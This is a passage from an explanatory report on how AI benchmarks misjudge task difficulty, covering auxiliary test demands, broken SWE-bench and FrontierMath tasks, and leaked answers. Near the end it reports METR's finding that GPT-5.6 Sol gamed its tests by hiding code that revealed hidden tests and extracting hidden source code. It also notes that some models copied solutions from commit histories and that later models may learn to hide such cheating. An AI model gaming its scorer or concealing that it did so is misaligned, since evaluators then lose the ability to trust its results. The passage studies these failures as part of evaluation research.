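The conclusion that length is the most important factor has two limitations. First, it depends on how far the researchers changed each setting, and there is no common unit for comparing 230 extra statements with nine levels of difficulty. Second, the puzzle and the answer together were limited to 32,000 tokens. At 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of space on 268 of 350 puzzles, so it could not have scored above 23% however well it reasoned. GPT-5 ran out of space on 32 puzzles, more than a third of its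 failures at that length. Lawsen's objection about output limits is therefore correct here, although it fails for the 8-disc Tower of Hanoi.

Distractors had a less obvious effect. Many models did worst when 25 to 50% of the statements were relevant, probably because a higher share means fewer distractors but more changes for the model to follow. In a puzzle with 100 statements, going from 5% to 50% relevant replaces 45 distractors with 45 such changes. Keeping the relevant statements fixed and adding distractors would isolate the effect of distraction better, though it would also make the puzzle longer.

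Kaiser and colleagues also found that, for 17 of the 22 models, accuracy on puzzles that were both long and intrinsically difficult fell by more than the separate effects of length and difficulty predicted. Intrinsic difficulty also made distractors more harmful. Testing length only on easy puzzles and difficulty only on short ones would therefore understate how hard long, difficult puzzles are for most models. No such effect was detectable for GPT-5 and o3, but they attempted only a tenth as many puzzles as most of the open models, which makes these effects harder to detect.

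### Whether models have a working memory to overload

If models had the limited working memory that cognitive load theory assumes in people, they should struggle in similar ways. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, presented at the EACL conference, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models standard psychological tests and compared the results with published human scores.

| Test | Models | People (approximate) |
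|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | 0% (typical limit: 7 digits) |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% (typical limit: 5 digits) |
| Remember items while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember items while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Say whether a symbol matches the one two turns ago | 68–89% | 91% |
| Work out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning | 12–32% | 77% |
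| Respond to the middle letter when its neighbors conflict | 40–60% | 93–96% |

Models beat people on most of the memory tests, often by a wide margin. In people, better working memory tends to go with better flexibility and attention, but the models' advantage didn't extend to either. In the card-sorting test, which measures flexibility, the models had to infer from feedback whether to sort by number, color or shape. Most scored about what they would get by picking one of the three rules at random. Giving them an explicit strategy raised the best score to 52%, still well below the human average.

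The memory tests are also a different task for a model than for a person, who hears the digits once and has to remember them. A model can look back at the digits in its prompt, so repeating 50 of them is closer to copying from a page. The models did worse when they had to manipulate the digits, even just reverse them, so using the information seems to limit them more than storing it.

Cognitive load theory therefore applies only partly to language models. Longer, more complex and more distracting tasks are harder for models too, but not because the models have a small memory store. Kaiser and colleagues similarly describe load in models as a limit on computation, not on biological memory. Ratings based on people would greatly overstate how hard it is for these models to repeat 50 digits and greatly understate how hard it is for them to sort cards.

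The six models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters and come from families released in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Reasoning largely removed one of the weaknesses. It raised accuracy on conflicting letters from 47% to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 64% to 98.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, though the models wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens for a choice that takes a person less than half a second. On card sorting, the best reasoning model reached only 53%, and the models often hadn't finished reasoning after 30,000 tokens.

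## Demands that come from the test and not from the ability tested

Llama 3.1 8B seemed unable to ignore conflicting letters until it could reason in writing before answering. Having to answer without written reasoning is an auxiliary demand, because it comes from how the researchers ran the test. An evaluator who overlooks such a demand understates how difficult the task is for the model and attributes the failure to the wrong ability.

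### Competence and performance

To handle this problem, psychologists distinguish performance from competence, as Noam Chomsky did for language in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats on an exam can perform well without competence, while one who knows the material can panic and perform badly.

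Child psychologists often meet the second case. Infants aged six to nine months can't say the names of things, but they look at an object when someone names it. If researchers accepted only spoken answers, they would conclude that these infants know no words.

Tests of animals have the same problem. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal and watch whether it uses its reflection to find and remove the mark. An animal may fail because it doesn't recognize itself, or because it doesn't mind having a mark. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review of such research, concludes that when one species does better than another, the test conditions are often the reason.

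In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this lesson to comparisons between people and machines. According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, he advised researchers to give the machine the same limits as the people, give the people the same limits as the machine, and adapt the task to each. When comparing arithmetic, for example, researchers could take away the model's calculator if the people have none, and take away the people's pen and paper if the model must answer at once. They could also type the problems for the model and read them aloud to the people.

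### One ability, two tests

Hu and Frank (2024) brought this idea from child psychology to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They point out that removing an auxiliary demand makes a test purer, but not necessarily easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas putting the numbers into a story adds a demand for reading.

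One study tested 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding test for each. The less demanding tests used the probabilities the model gave to words or answers, so the model didn't have to write an answer or understand a question about language.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Smaller gap in larger models? |
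|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits of a matrix | Compare the probabilities of several listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one | Same direction, but not statistically significant |
| Word prediction | Put the text inside a question about which word comes next | Give the model the text alone | Yes (p = 0.005) |
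| Grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes, but only just significant (p = 0.046) |

In one matrix, the first row is [5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7], the second is [8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2], and the third begins [1 2 2] [5 2 7]. The middle digit stays the same along each row, the first digits are always 1, 5 and 8 in some order, and the last digits are always 2, 3 and 7, so the missing cell is [8 2 3]. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer.

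Models generally did worse on the more demanding tests, and the gap tended to be largest for the smallest models. The Pythia family was the main exception, since its gap hardly changed with size in three of the four comparisons. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on matrices and word prediction at ten points during its training, and both abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests. Failing a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability when the model is small or only partly trained.

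Guessing could explain part of this result. Suppose a model picks blindly between the two answers to a trick question whenever it doesn't know which is correct. A model that knows 5% of the answers will write the correct answer 5% of the time but pick it 52.5% of the time, a gap of 3.0 in log odds, the unit Hu and Frank used. A model that knows 80% will write the correct answer 80% of the time and pick it 90% of the time, a gap of 0.8. The gap shrinks even though neither model has any trouble with writing. The grammar and word prediction comparisons are better evidence because they avoid this problem. Blind guessing scores 50% on both grammar tests, and word prediction involves no choice between answers.

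These models date from 2024 or before, but a reasoning model from 2025 showed a similar gap. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) took 69 verbal puzzles that OpenAI's o1 had solved and DeepSeek-R1 never had. When R1 saw a right and a wrong answer side by side, it picked the right one 96% of the time. *ReasoningWeekly* concludes that models can have the knowledge an answer requires and still fail to produce it. But people also find it easier to check an answer than to think of one, and the puzzles test thinking of one, so the less demanding test seems to measure a different ability.

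### Demands that people tend to overlook

Models receive text as tokens, which makes tasks about letters harder, as the *SyntaxBench* experiments showed. But not every failure on these tasks can be blamed on tokens. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 a spelling test. The models could reliably spell their tokens, so the researchers considered it fair to test them on letters.

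One of their tasks was to form a word from the second letters of seven other words. The second letters of "prequel leaping ascetic splurge policed invader edifice" spell "respond". All five models were much worse at this than at joining *first* letters, a far more common exercise in text on the internet. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's later model o1-preview scored 99.9% on second letters and 100% on first letters. The earlier models' failures therefore don't show that reading text as tokens makes the task impossible.

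A second demand is having to answer without written working. In theory, a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but each token it writes gives it another pass. Millière and Rathkopf give an example in which a model gets extra computation without writing anything. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat its internal computation as many times as researchers choose. In one problem, somebody puts glow sticks into jars to make lamps, and has to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. After a few repetitions the model favored "jars", but more repetitions alone were enough for it to favor the correct answer, "glow sticks".

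People also get instructions and practice that models don't. Lampinen's re-test of nested grammar required matching verbs to subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the guard whom the thieves fear carries are heavy" (an illustration, not one of his sentences), where "fear" goes with the thieves, "carries" with the guard and "are" with the keys. After a few examples, the models also succeeded on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the human experiment.

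Examples that explain a task can also teach a model how to do it. An evaluator can reduce that risk by using examples with a simpler structure than the test sentences. Instructions written for people don't always help a model, either. In a study of analogies, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tried a prompt that resembled their instructions to people, including a solved example, but all three GPT models did better with a plainer prompt.

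A fourth demand arises when the right answer is unlikely text. McCoy and colleagues had models decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The procedure is the same, so a person who applied it carefully should do about equally well on both.

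The researchers explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to:

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second how likely the answer is as a piece of text. The second factor matters only when the decoder is imperfect, because a perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero. In a sentence saying that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 replaced "chanted" with "changed", which differs by one letter in the code. Suppose the model's reading of the code favors "chanted" by 4 to 1, but "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favor of "changed", so the model will usually get the word wrong.

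Likely text also helps a model that can't fully decode the message, because it can guess words from context. The 51% may therefore overstate how well GPT-4 decodes, and the 13% may understate it. GPT-4 seems to have had no general method, since it scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, the most common on the internet, and below 3% on the other 22.

### The dispute over letter strings

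The need to count is harder to classify, and researchers have argued about it at length. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of these problems.

Lewis and Mitchell repeated the experiment with altered alphabets, in which some letters changed places or symbols replaced the letters. The prompt showed the new alphabet in full. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The models did much worse with the altered alphabets than with the ordinary one, while people did about as well with both. On the most complex problems all three scored low, with people at 26% and GPT-4 at 20%.

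Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making. Replying to an earlier version of this work, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets also require counting. For example, an altered alphabet might contain the runs "k w b f z t" and "q a h v g m". If "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", what should "k w b f" become? The letter m comes two places after v, and the letter two places after f is t, so the answer is "k w b t". A solver has to work out how far apart the letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly.

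To test this explanation, they let GPT-4 write and run code. It used the code to look up each letter's position and did about as well as people, but it did significantly worse without code.

But the two conditions also differed in whether GPT-4 could reason in writing. Without code, the prompt told it to provide only the answer, whereas with code it was free to reason and typically did so at length. The improvement could therefore have come from the written reasoning, the code or both.

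Lewis and Mitchell also reject the premise that solving the problems requires working out letters' positions in the alphabet. They argue that a solver only has to understand what it means for one letter to follow another to continue a sequence. To check whether the models understood this, they asked for the next and previous letters in the altered alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly and named the previous one correctly in at least 97% of cases, but it still failed many analogies. Problems that involve only neighboring letters require no counting beyond one, so difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for failures on them.

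Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They argue that even if people don't number the letters, they still have to keep track of how many steps to take, and they can look back at the printed alphabet as they do it. This is a good reply for problems that skip a letter, but it does less to explain failures on neighboring letters.

The results by problem type don't settle the dispute either. GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 problems wrong. It missed nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter, and in those nine it hadn't used code to measure the gap, which supports the counting explanation. But it also missed all 20 problems that required repairing a faulty sequence, where numbers are less useful. Many of those answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example, so it would be too harsh to call them failures of analogy.

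A cleaner experiment would keep the answer-only prompt but print each letter's position next to the letter. If GPT-4's accuracy then rose to the human level, counting would have been the obstacle. A separate condition would allow written reasoning without code. Newer models need the same tests, since even *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare models with people on letter strings.

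### The argument against reading failure as inability

Millière and Rathkopf use such cases in a general argument against auxiliary oversight, their name for assuming that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the ability. The argument has three premises:

1. Competence and performance can come apart in both directions, so a solver can pass without the ability or fail despite having it.
2. Factors outside the tested ability can make a competent language model fail.
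3. An evaluator who treats every failure as inability ignores these factors.

Both failure and success on a test are therefore evidence about a model's ability that further testing can overturn.

The first premise is familiar from the human case. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a capacity to meet a standard, which a machine can have, so the premise doesn't assume that models have human-like knowledge.

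For the second premise they describe three kinds of factor: auxiliary demands, limits on computation (as in Huginn's case), and interference between processes inside the model. Researchers found such interference in small networks trained to add as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network first memorizes the answers in its training data and later develops a general method. For a while the memorized answers interfere with this method, so the network fails on new sums although it already contains a method that works. This is strong evidence that interference can happen, but we can't infer from a small network with one task how often it happens in a large language model.

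The third premise is true by definition of anyone who treats *every* failure as inability, but this doesn't show how many evaluators do so. The conclusion could be true even if most failures come from a lack of ability.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second error, mechanistic chauvinism, which affects models that succeed. It means denying that a model has an ability merely because it solves the task differently from people. They argue that competence depends on having a method that works on new cases, and that this method need not be the one people use. A model that stored a huge table of sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but a model with a general procedure would be, even if no person adds that way.

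One objection is that human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so it should be the standard. The reply is that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but a definition that required working the way humans do would rule out machines before anyone had tested them.

This reply defends GPT-4's use of code against the complaint that people don't solve analogies by running programs. It doesn't address Lewis and Mitchell's better complaint that the inventors of letter-string problems wanted arithmetic to play no part in them. If a program turns an analogy into arithmetic, the test may no longer measure analogy. To find out, we can check whether the method still works when arithmetic doesn't help, and on the repair problems it mostly didn't.

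### When a demand is auxiliary

Millière and Rathkopf call a task demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability that researchers want to measure. Asking a model which sentence is "more correct" adds such a demand to a test of sensitivity to grammar. The demand is independent of that sensitivity, since a child can speak grammatically without being able to discuss grammar.

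Whether the second condition holds depends on how researchers describe the ability. Counting is independent of the ability to solve analogies in general, but it is part of the ability to solve them in unfamiliar alphabets. Researchers can write the description down before the test to avoid changing it to suit the result.

Elsewhere the two authors suggest a causal condition instead, under which a failure is auxiliary if it comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. This can change how we classify a failure. The probability of a sentence has nothing to do with how a cipher works, so by the conceptual condition it is an auxiliary demand. But the tendency to produce likely text that makes GPT-4 write "changed" also helps it decode ordinary sentences, so by the causal condition the failure counts against the model. The causal condition seems better for predicting how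 a model will behave on new messages, because the same tendency will affect its answers there too.

Without some restriction on blaming auxiliary demands, an evaluator could excuse every failure, because any task has features that one can call auxiliary after the fact. Even the failures of a model that can't reason at all could be explained this way. The explanation becomes testable when someone names the demand and removes it while leaving everything else unchanged. If the model still fails, that demand doesn't explain the failure.

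Passing the lighter test doesn't always show that a model has the ability, because the lighter test may give away part of the answer. One way to check is to give the same help to a solver known to lack the ability and see whether its score rises. Offering two answers to choose from raises the score of random guessing from zero to 50%, so a higher score on multiple choice doesn't by itself reveal a hidden ability. Spelling out "strawberry" with spaces passes this check, because somebody who can't count still can't give the number of r's.

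Researchers can also look inside the model for the mechanism, which Millière and Rathkopf consider the most direct approach. They acknowledge the risk of finding something that looks like the right mechanism but contributes little to what the model does.

### Whether larger models, written reasoning and tools remove the gap

Larger models handle many auxiliary demands better, as Hu and Frank found, but the demands still affect them. Although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on nearly all of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, it still did worse on rare tasks than on common ones, and worse when the correct answer was unlikely text than when it was likely.

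Written reasoning has a similar effect. It considerably raised GPT-4's accuracy on ciphers, but probability still influenced the results. Probability also influenced o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, but partly because the tasks had become too easy for a difference to show. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did better in alphabetical order than in reverse order.

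The length of o1-preview's reasoning also showed a difference in difficulty that its accuracy didn't. It used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, although it was almost perfect at both.

Those results date from 2024 and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models. Later work on other models still finds some of the same obstacles. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that no model it tested did well on every cipher, and that all of them made many mistakes with names in two of the ciphers. The paper attributes this to weak reasoning with symbols, but names are also hard to guess from context, so the mistakes with names fit McCoy and colleagues' explanation too. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), written reasoning reduced but did not remove the effect of tokens in modest-sized models.

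Reasoning can add a demand because the model needs room to write, which is why output limits became an issue in the dispute over Apple's puzzles.

Tools can remove a demand when a program does the part that is hard for the model. McCoy and colleagues saw this informally when a version of GPT-4 ran code on their tasks. But the model has to recognize when it needs the tool, as GPT-4's nine mistakes with skipped letters show. The score also measures the model and the tool together, so an employer who will provide the tool can use it to judge what to expect, but it is little evidence of what the model can do without the tool.

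### When the format helps the model

Test conditions can also make a solver look better than it is. *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* reports that rats ended up more accurate than people on one of two visual tasks, and attributes this to the rule for ending the training. People learned within a few tens of trials, and their training ended as soon as they were reliably better than chance, so their final scores were lower.

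Digit matrices are a clear example for language models. The missing cell usually comes last, but Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position without changing the puzzles' rules.

| Solver | Missing cell last | Missing cell anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% |

GPT-4 scored 9 percentage points above people when the missing cell was at the end, but 29 points below them when the cell could be anywhere. It could find the missing cell, since it gave the right position in all nine cases that the researchers checked. The usual format, with the missing cell at the end, probably helps because the cell is then also the next piece of text, which models are trained to predict.

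A defender of GPT-4 could call the moved cell an auxiliary demand and treat 81% as the fair score, while a critic could call the usual position undeserved help and treat 48% as the fair score. The difference between the scores fits both interpretations, but it rules out the claim that GPT-4 was better than people at this kind of reasoning whatever the format.

The order of the answers had a similar effect. Lewis and Mitchell had GPT-4 choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It got all 18 problems right when the right story came first and 13 when it came second, while people got 78% right in either order. An evaluator who always put the right story first would have reported a perfect score. With only 18 problems, the size of the effect is uncertain, but Webb and colleagues' original data showed the same pattern, with 16 right answers when the right story came first and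 11 when it came second.

McCoy and colleagues argue that tests designed for people are especially likely to miss such weaknesses. There are usually many ways to get a task wrong, and a test for people checks for the mistakes that people make. Few people would think to test decoding separately on likely and unlikely sentences, because the difference should hardly matter for a person. A cipher test made up of ordinary sentences would have measured GPT-4's accuracy as 51% and missed that it drops to 13% on unlikely sentences.

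## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and shortcuts

Anyone who labels a task's difficulty assumes that the task works as its author intended. Suppose an engineer judges that a bug takes 15 minutes to fix. That may be accurate for the intended task, but if the scoring software accepts only one function name and the instructions don't mention it, the actual task is much harder. It may even be impossible, like the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. The task can also be much easier than its label, if the model saw the fix during training or finds a way to make the scorer accept a bad one.

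### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that annotators sorted into time bands, has 500 tasks. Each comes from a problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to score its work. Programmers wrote many of those tests to check one particular fix, so a different correct fix can fail them.

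OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it created the benchmark in 2024. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked the faults they reported.

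The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). About 49 had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the instructions, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use that name. About 26 others had tests for features that the instructions left out. In one of these, the original programmers had fixed three bugs, but the instructions describe only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

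The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI started from tasks that o3 didn't regularly pass. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. Few of the 362 tasks that o3 regularly passes can have tests that reject correct solutions, but some may have tests that accept bad ones, and an audit that starts from failures won't find those.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved 97% of the other tasks. The slowdown might then have been mostly due to this limit. But 83.6% wasn't a strict limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI published no corrected scores. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

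That recommendation lasted until July 2026. On SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

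Most of the faults made tasks harder, because the tests were too strict or the instructions were misleading or left out requirements. But some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which made those tasks easier than labeled. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, again without publishing corrected scores. We can't calculate them by assuming that models fail every broken task, because the best model must have passed at least 105 of them. Its score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. Tests that check too little were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with some other main fault. By the agents' lower counts, at least 26 were.

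Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses about what the tests required, and others may have been copied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

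### Mathematics problems with errors

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Software compares the model's final answer with the stored one, so it rejects a correct answer if the stored one is wrong.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which was far too low an estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the results, the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. This error rate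 covers the whole benchmark, unlike the figure for SWE-bench Verified.

After the correction, Epoch AI's newsletter reported similar rankings but higher scores for all models, so the errors had made the models look weaker. This is good evidence of understated difficulty, though mathematics problems with exact answers are a special case. A wrong answer key almost always makes these problems harder, because a model is very unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

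It is less clear how much the scores rose. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a similar score of about 75% on the new version. Without its two public problems, Tier 4 shrank from 48 problems to 41, so GPT-5.5 went from 17 correct answers to about 30, a gain of about 13. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in this tier, so the corrections would not quite explain the rise even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards. Luck or different test settings probably contributed.

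Before the review, faulty problems could easily be mistaken for problems beyond the models' ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) pooled all available runs and found that at least one model had solved 165 (57%) of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Extrapolating to many more attempts gave a limit of about 70%. The analysis allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none.

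We would expect that result if the problems were too hard, but also if their answer keys were wrong. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so the allowance of 10% was probably much too small. We can't say how many of the unsolved problems were faulty, since models may have solved some of the faulty ones.

### Answers seen in training

A leaked answer makes a task easier than its difficulty label indicates. OpenAI first noticed leaks on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved the 31 nearly impossible tasks. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 stated that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Someone without that knowledge would have had to guess the name.

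To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution and tried various prompts to get the other model to reproduce it. Another model checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

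This method shows that a model has seen a task, but not that it would have failed without having seen it. A model that remembers a simple fix might well have found it anyway. OpenAI says that exposure made success more likely, but doesn't estimate by how much or report what share of the tasks had leaked.

Another way to check for leaked answers is to compare a model's scores on problems its developer could have seen with its scores on problems the developer couldn't have seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it, but Epoch AI withholds some problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for the uncorrected version of the benchmark. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't.

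The first difference is in the direction a leak would cause and the second is in the opposite direction, but neither is statistically significant. The two Tier 4 groups had only 28 and 20 problems, and errors in the problems could have affected one group more than the other. The comparison therefore shows no sign of a large leak but could easily miss a small one.

### Passing without doing the work

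A model can also pass a task by exploiting the way it is scored. METR (2026) saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

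The model's time horizon depends heavily on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The model's ranking also depends on which value is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

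Counting cheating as failure is fair if the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it understates the model's ability if it could have. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability, because the task's length is based on how long people took to do the work, and tricking the scorer may take far less time.

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. It also biases the results if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts are then disproportionately ones that were going well.

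METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Judging by other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it believes that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

### Why the two kinds of error don't cancel

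Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 20 are impossible as written, 10 have leaked answers, and 70 are fair. A model passes 70 of the 100. If it passed all 10 leaked tasks and none of the impossible ones, it solved 60 of the 70 fair tasks. That is 86%, so the published score of 70% understates the model's ability.

One might hope that impossible tasks and leaked answers would roughly balance out, but the balance depends on how good the model is. Other models on the same benchmark would score as follows:

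| Fair tasks solved | Share of fair tasks | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 70 | 14% | 20% |
| 35 of 70 | 50% | 45% |
| 60 of 70 | 86% | 70% |
| 70 of 70 | 100% | 80% |

The published score is too high for the weakest model and too low for the others. The errors cancel only for a model that solves a third of the fair tasks. Progress also looks slower than it is, since an improvement of 72 percentage points on the fair tasks, from 14% to 86%, raises the published score by only 50 points.

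Leaked answers can also raise scores from one model to the next when ability hasn't improved. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the answers to 10 of them leak after an older model has finished training. The older model solves 60 of the fair tasks and none of the leaked ones, so it scores 60%. A newer model that solves the same 60 tasks and has memorized the 10 leaked answers scores 70%, although it is no better at the work.

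Faulty tasks matter most for the best models, because they make up a larger share of those models' failures. The weakest model in the table fails 80 tasks, a quarter of them impossible. The share is two thirds for the model that solves 86% of the fair tasks, and it would be 100% for a model that solved all of them. Evaluators who study the best models' few failures to learn what those models can't do may therefore mostly be studying mistakes in the benchmark.

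Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, for example, records corrections to two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. The first problem had a faulty grader, and regrading the old answers showed that only versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro had been right. For the second, Epoch AI corrected the problem statement and retested every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and just two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. The errors had therefore lowered only the strongest models' scores.

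Shortcuts also distort METR's estimates most on its longest tasks, because there are few of them. If METR wrongly accepts a few passes on these tasks, a model's estimated time horizon could rise by many hours.

### Checking passes as well as failures

Evaluators can find many overly hard tasks by examining the ones that strong models keep failing, as OpenAI did. If several models give the same "wrong" answer, that is a reason to recheck the answer key. Several models solved one public FrontierMath problem as it was written, but their answer didn't match the key because the problem statement contained a mistake.

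Finding tasks that are too easy requires looking at successes, which raise less suspicion than failures. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers reported overly lenient tests more than twice as often as the AI agents did, so even a deliberate search can miss many such tests. Impossible tasks can help because an honest solver should almost never pass one. A pass therefore suggests a leak, a shortcut or a lucky guess, and the model's written reasoning may show which.

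That evidence is useful only while models reason openly about what they are doing. METR warns that if later models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to hide it. Their passes would then look more trustworthy because less cheating was detected, even though they were not.

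## Test tasks compared with ordinary work

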